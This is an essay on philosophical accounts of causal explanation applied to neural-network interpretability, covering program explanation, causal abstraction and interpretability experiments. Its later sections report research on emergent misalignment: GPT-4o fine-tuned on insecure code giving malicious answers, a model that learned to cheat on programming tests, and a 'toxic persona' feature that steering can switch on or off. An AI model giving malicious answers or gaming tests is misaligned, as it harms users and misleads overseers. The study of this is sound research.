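Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thinking in children and animals. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. If each item is coded as 0 or 1, the input is four numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the shapes and *x*₃ and *x*₄ for the faces. The high-level model has one variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the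 faces match. It outputs "yes" when these two variables have the same value.

The network's first hidden layer contains four units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  and  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)  and  *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Write *p* for *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* for *h*₃ + *h*₄. The rest of the network then simplifies to

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

where an output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". The map translates *h*₁ and *h*₂ into "the shapes match" if they are equal and into "the shapes do not match" otherwise. It treats *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way for the faces.

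An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input but sets some of its units to the values they take on another. For example, the network outputs "yes" for both (0, 0, 1, 1), in which both pairs match, and (1, 0, 0, 1), in which neither does. We can run it on (0, 0, 1, 1) again, but with *h*₃ and *h*₄ set to their values for (1, 0, 0, 1).

| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Shapes match? | Faces match? | *y* | Answer |
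|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | no | no | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) with *h*₃ and *h*₄ from (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | 0.01 | no |

The output changes to "no", although it was "yes" for both original inputs. The high-level model predicts this, because the shapes now count as matching and the faces do not. It also correctly predicts the results of other swaps of this kind, because *p* and *q* are always 0 for a pair that matches and 1 for a pair that doesn't, and *y* depends only on *p* and *q*.

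Looking inside the network can also rule out a procedure that gives all the right answers. One such procedure compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. It is correct for all sixteen possible inputs, but the network doesn't follow it. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set all four hidden units to 0, yet the first and third items match only in (0, 0, 0, 0), so the hidden layer has lost information that the procedure needs. The procedure is behaviourally faithful to the network but not explanatorily faithful, so causal abstraction can serve the mechanists' purposes as well.

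Networks that learn the task from examples match the high-level model less neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in one such network, no group of units matched the model's variables, but rotating the space of a layer's activations revealed them. The sentiment variable in GPT-2 and Pythia is also a direction rather than a group of units. Swaps along that direction often failed on real film reviews, so a high-level model with a single sentiment variable is at best an approximate abstraction of how the networks process those reviews. How freely researchers may choose such variables is disputed.

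A variable that passes these tests must also be connected in some way to the faces before we can say that the network *represents* them as matching. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The swap shows how misrepresentation can happen, since the faces in (0, 0, 1, 1) match, but after the intervention the network processes them as if they did not.

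### More than programming

Causal abstraction closely resembles program explanation. In the example, the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) for *h*₃ and *h*₄ both realize "the faces do not match". When the shapes match, either realizer leads to the answer "no", so the high-level property programs for that answer. In general, causal abstraction requires realizers of the same high-level state to have the same high-level effects, which is close to how Pettit defines programming.

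Causal abstraction also requires that a property *make a difference* to the effect. Pettit says that a property does this if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Woodward's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red shows why the condition about absence matters. If the pigeon is shown a scarlet card, being scarlet programs for the peck, since any scarlet card would have led to one. But a crimson card would have led to one too, so the absence of scarlet does not program for the absence of a peck. A causal model whose only variable was "scarlet or not" would fail as an abstraction, because it would have to predict the same result for crimson and blue. A model that used "red or not" instead could predict a peck for crimson and none for blue.

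Buijsman uses the pigeon to argue that more abstract variables can make an explanation deeper. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because whatever is scarlet is red, but not the other way round. Citing red is better because it gives the right answer in more cases. Buijsman also discusses a classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. "The image is mostly yellow" would explain the mistake better than a list of yellow pixels if the classifier makes the same mistake with other mostly yellow images.

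An explanation can also be too abstract. One could say that the pigeon pecked because it received a red stimulus, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to its brain. This more abstract explanation covers every peck, but it explains this one less well, because the alternatives to red are irrelevant here. Buijsman therefore wants variables that are abstract but still specific to the case. On this account, describing smaller parts does not automatically make an explanation deeper, though a mechanist might expect it to.

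Geiger and colleagues add that a good explanation should help predict behaviour in new cases. A child who solves the task by comparing relations should also solve it when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. An abstraction that held only for the original pictures would be less informative about what the child can do.

Jackson and Pettit could accept most of this, since they also value higher-level explanations for the information they give about other possible histories. They disagree with interventionists about efficacy. By their reasoning, the activations produce the answer, and whether the faces match has no causal efficacy of its own. An interventionist replies that changing whether the faces match changes the answer, which is enough to make it a cause. Replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0) leaves the answer the same, so it would be strange to count the exact activations as the cause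 and not the property the two patterns share. If higher-level properties are causes in this full sense, the paradox of 1990 does not arise, and there is no need for a kind of relevance without efficacy.

The interventionist also has an answer to the argument from screening off. Once we know that *h*₃ and *h*₄ are (0, 1), learning that the faces do not match tells us nothing new about the output. But the values of *h*₃ and *h*₄ determine the high-level variable, so we cannot change that variable while keeping them at (0, 1). Holding the realizer fixed is therefore not a fair test of whether the high-level variable makes a difference.

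This answer conflicts with a literal reading of Woodward's definition, which requires an intervention on *x* to leave the other causes of *y* unchanged. Any change to the hidden layer's encoding of whether the faces match also changes *h*₃ or *h*₄, which are themselves causes of the answer. Read literally, the definition would rule out interventions on any variable of this kind. Interventionists therefore have to make an exception for realizers, and anyone who thinks that only the realizers cause the answer will ask what justifies it. More successful swaps would not settle the dispute, because Jackson and Pettit would predict the same results.

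## The disputed points and the evidence on them

### Does having the weights make high-level accounts redundant?

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can easily calculate what it would have done on another input or with a changed activation, by running it again. Nobody can calculate what each molecule in a flask of boiling water would have done if the collisions had gone differently. Jackson and Pettit saw information about other possible histories as the special contribution of program explanations, but for a neural network this information seems to be available already. A critic can therefore compare high-level interpretations to the fragility of a glass, which adds almost nothing to an explanation once we know the glass's structure.

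One version of interventionism makes this objection stronger. Franklin-Hall (2016) writes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's early account ranks explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. A high-level explanation mentions fewer of the features that the effect depends on, so it answers fewer of these questions and always ranks below the detailed explanation.

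A defender can reply that a fact isn't part of the explanation of an output just because it can be derived from the weights. The weights are the same for every output the network produces. If an explanation included everything that follows from them, the explanation of why a model called a film review positive would also include its answers about chess and tax law. The explanations of any two outputs would differ only in the input they mentioned. Someone therefore has to pick out which of the facts implied by the weights bear on this output, for example that the model would still have answered "positive" if the reviewer had worded the praise differently.

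The critic is right about very small networks. In the example with two activations, the network's last step is to check whether 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* is greater than 1, so anyone who writes down this step has already described the positive region. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 chunks of text has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten chunks each. Its developers can compute its answer to any one of these prompts, but not to all of them. Even a complete list of answers, like the physicist's list of possible histories, would not show what its entries have in common.

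The critic may answer that this is only a human limitation, and that a being with unlimited computing power would find the pattern. But finding the pattern would mean finding the high-level property, so it wouldn't show that the being could do without that property. This reply leaves open whether the high-level explanation is better in itself or just more convenient for us. Franklin-Hall distinguishes these two claims and thinks philosophers of science have long looked for a defence of the first without finding one.

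People can have all of a model's weights and still lack an explanation of its behavior. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI's own researchers, who had access to the weights, also found it surprising. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" are quite different descriptions, and they looked for a high-level property that would connect the two.

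### Is relevance without efficacy enough?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if mental properties are distinct from physical ones, they cause nothing. His argument is about minds and brains, but it also applies to neural networks. Suppose a model's belief that a review is positive is distinct from its activations. The activations are enough to produce the answer, so the belief could only be an additional cause, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment. Such coincidences happen, but it is hard to accept that one occurs every time a belief leads to an answer. The activations therefore exclude the belief as a cause. Beakley, in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim's remark that the problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation".

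Jackson and Pettit agree that the belief is not efficacious, but deny that this makes it irrelevant. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, reports that Kim saw little difference between program explanation and his own earlier model of *supervenient causation*. On that model, one higher-level property is a supervenient cause of another if the lower-level property that fixes the first causes the lower-level property that fixes the second. Kim considered such causes *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they do nothing themselves and can at most give us information about what happens at the lower level.

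The two models are not equivalent, however, as the network with two activations shows. Under the new rule, which depends only on *x*, being in the positive region does not program for "positive". But the state (1, 1) lies in the region and causes that output, so when the layer is in that state, being in the region is a supervenient cause of the output by the definition above. The models differ because Kim's definition depends only on the actual realizer, while programming also depends on what the other realizers would have done.

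Demeter finds other differences. Kim's model makes mental properties depend only on a system's internal parts, whereas Jackson and Pettit designed theirs for beliefs whose content depends partly on the surroundings. Kim's model also needs a bottom level, because if every level rested on a lower one, there would be no genuine causes anywhere. This creates a problem for anyone who uses Kim's argument to deny that a neural network's beliefs are causes but still regards its activations as causes. Electric charges in a chip realize the activations, so by the same reasoning the charges would exclude the activations as causes.

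A different criticism concerns the word "ensures". In *Beyond Program Explanation*, Macdonald and Macdonald (2007) ask how a higher-level property can ensure, without causing anything, that an efficacious property is present. They say the comparison with a computer program does not help, because a program seems to cause the electrical events in the machine. If a belief and its realizer are separate events, "ensures" is naturally read as causal there too, but Pettit rules that reading out. Macdonald and Macdonald prefer to say that the mental event and the physical event are a single event with both a mental and a physical property.

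To be in the positive region is to be in one of the states that make it up, so no mechanism has to connect the general fact with the particular one. The same is true of the decaying atoms. Boiling is different, as Macdonald and Macdonald note, because the molecule that cracks the flask does not realize the boiling. In that case, the guarantee comes from statistics.

The objection is harder to answer for a belief. We can't establish that believing a review to be positive ensures that the layer is in the region until we have an account of what the belief consists in. Even if the belief is only relevant and not efficacious, it can explain why the answer would have stayed the same under some changes and not under others, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks a belief explains an answer only if the belief itself brings the answer about.

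### Which properties count?

Any network that produces an output has the trivial property of being in some state that leads to that output. This property programs for the output, and nothing in the definition of programming excludes it. Franklin-Hall shows that interventionists have the same problem, because they count anything with at least two possible values as a variable.

In one of Franklin-Hall's examples, a car takes a bend at 50 miles per hour and crashes. A low-level explanation of the crash uses a speed variable with the values "50" and "20", and a high-level one uses a variable with the values "over 30" and "not over 30". Interventionists who prefer the high-level explanation usually appeal to *proportionality*, the requirement that a cause be just enough for its effect. Franklin-Hall argues that the low-level explanation also meets this requirement, as Woodward states it, because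 the car crashes at 50 and not at 20. The requirement therefore gives no reason to prefer either level.

An interventionist could add that the variable's values must cover all the possibilities, which would exclude "50 or 20". But this requirement favors explanations that are too general. The variable that meets it best groups together everything that would have led to the crash, and an explanation that cites that variable gives almost no information. In a neural network, that variable is the trivial property. Franklin-Hall also considers balancing this requirement against *stability*, roughly how well a causal relation holds up when circumstances change, and concludes that this balance does not yield the explanations scientists give. Franklin-Hall holds that the proper remedy is to restrict which variables are allowed, and that every causal theory of explanation needs some such restriction,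 which would include Jackson and Pettit's.

Jackson and Pettit's account has less trouble than its rivals with some properties that seem irrelevant to an effect. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* gives the example of someone who holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets an electric shock. The ladder is opaque, and the features that make it opaque overlap with those that make it conduct electricity. A test based only on what would have happened if the ladder had not been opaque can therefore count its opacity as a cause of the shock. On Jackson and Pettit's account, opacity does not program for the shock, because a dry wooden ladder is also opaque and would not have caused one.

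Causal abstraction requires a high-level model to predict the results of interventions. This seems to make it a stricter test, but it becomes too easy to pass if researchers can use any map to translate activations into high-level states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted maps can fit any network to any algorithm. They also found maps that perfectly fitted language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models could not do.

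Suppose that a layer produces different activations for every input. A sufficiently complicated map can then look up which input produced a given set of activations and supply the value the algorithm would have computed for that input, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. This would fail on the first hidden layer of the network that compares shapes and faces, because that layer gives the same activations for several different inputs. Most layers of a large network probably discard much less information.

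Four restrictions would exclude the trivial cases:

1. *Independent definition*: one can say what the property is without mentioning the output it is meant to explain. "Being in some state that leads to 'positive'" fails.
2. *New cases*: researchers identify the property with one set of inputs and test it on others, preferably on other kinds of behaviour too. A list of states compiled after the fact fails.
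3. *A simple map*: the rule for reading the property from the activations is too simple to do the network's work, and rules of the same kind find nothing comparable in a random network. The look-up map fails.
4. *Difference-making*: without the property, the output would probably have been different. "Scarlet" fails for a pigeon that pecks at anything red.

The restriction to simple maps is the hardest to make precise. Many researchers allow only directions in activation space, like the sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia. That excludes the look-up map, but it also assumes that networks store information as directions, and a network could store some of it in more complicated ways. Researchers have not agreed on how complicated a map can be.

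### How can an experiment show programming?

To show that a high-level property programs for an output, an experiment has to show that the output follows with high probability across many realizers of the property. A correlation between the property and the output is not enough, nor is an intervention that makes a rare output somewhat more likely but still rare.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each unit of a network as a reason for or against various statements, such as "this image shows a 3". To calculate how strongly a unit supports a statement *A*, they start with equal probabilities for all the images in a sample. They then multiply each image's probability by *e* raised to the unit's activation on that image, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The unit's strength is

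½ log (odds of *A* afterwards ÷ odds of *A* before)

Suppose only one of four images shows a 3, and a unit has activation 2 on that image and 0 on the rest. The odds of a 3 rise from 1/3 to *e*²/3, so the ratio is *e*² and the strength is 1. So far the method has found only a correlation, since nobody has changed anything in the network.

Hornischer and Leitgeb then intervened on a network that reads handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and set each to *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the unit's average activation and *a* its current one. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a change to any of the nine other digits counted as a success. The intervention was also large. A unit with an average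 of 1 and a current activation of 2 ends up at −5, which may be far from anything an image would produce. A change of that size might alter the answer no matter which units were chosen, and the main experiment includes no comparison with 20 random units. The experiment shows that these units can affect the network's answer, but not that a high-level property ensures that answer.

In the opposite test, which was harder, Hornischer and Leitgeb took images of other digits, selected the 20 units that most strongly supported the chosen digit, and set each to *m* − 5*a*. The network then gave the chosen digit in about 60 percent of cases, except for 3, 4 and 9. If the change had only switched the answer to another digit at random, the rate would have been about 11 percent. This is good evidence that the intervention makes a particular answer more likely, but 60 percent is well short of ensuring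 it. When they trained a network both to read digits and to strengthen its reasons, the rate rose to between 60 and 80 percent for all ten digits.

They got higher rates with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that classified sentences from film reviews. Changing ten activations per sentence reversed 97.9 percent of its correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6 percent of its correct "negative" ones. Those rates are close to what ensuring requires. However, the researchers intervened in the last layer, just before the model output "a) positive" or "b) negative". The activations there might represent the model's upcoming answer more than its assessment of the review, and using them to explain that answer would be close to explaining a breakage by fragility. Similar changes also made the model's free text about the film *Titanic* more positive or more negative, which counts against this suspicion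 because that task had no lettered options.

OpenAI's experiments concern a broader property, the kind of character a model is playing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They analyzed the models' activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few of its many *features*, each with its own direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a method called *steering*, and identified the ten that most increased malicious answers.

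The strongest of these features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and to prompts that tell a model to play an unscrupulous character. The researchers call it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. These results are causal evidence. The feature also meets the demand for an independent definition, because one can describe what it responds to without mentioning emergent misalignment.

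The same feature also separated the misaligned models from the others perfectly, but this is a correlation. The feature became more active when as little as 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still gave no malicious answers on the main test. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and that model also scored zero on the main test. A rise in the feature's activity may be a useful warning, but it does not guarantee that a model will give malicious answers.

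In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the steering on four models with public weights. For each model, they chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested things like manipulation, sarcasm or a harmful persona. A judge model graded the models' answers to eight open-ended questions.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate of misaligned answers |
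|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so disturbing the network is not enough to produce it. But only a fifth of the chosen features had the effect, so a sinister description is poor evidence that a feature programs for sinister behaviour. Steering away from the strongest features in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 also did not consistently suppress misalignment, so a model can apparently become misaligned in more than one way.

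Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on web pages that strongly activated particular features. This raised the activity of 21 of the 23 features they tested, but human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge Gupta and colleagues' criticism that the standard test for emergent misalignment is unrealistic and depends heavily on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds.

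Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also tested what happens when the property is absent. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. This gave a small set of directions, largely shared across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

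The zero result may not show that the model needs these directions to become misaligned, because removing them also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. It may have failed to become broadly misaligned only because it had learned so little from that data. The other half of the experiment does not have this problem, but a rate of 45.4 percent shows a raised probability, not a guarantee.

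Whether such rates are high enough for programming depends on the effect one wants to explain. Suppose that a steered model gives a misaligned answer 62 percent of the time, whatever the question, and that its answers are independent. The chance that at least one of five answers is misaligned is then 1 − 0.38⁵, or more than 99 percent. The persona would make a misaligned answer to any one question only likely, but it would nearly ensure that the model gives at least one in a short conversation. Real answers are not independent, and some questions draw out misaligned answers much more often than others, so the true chance of getting at least one could be much lower.
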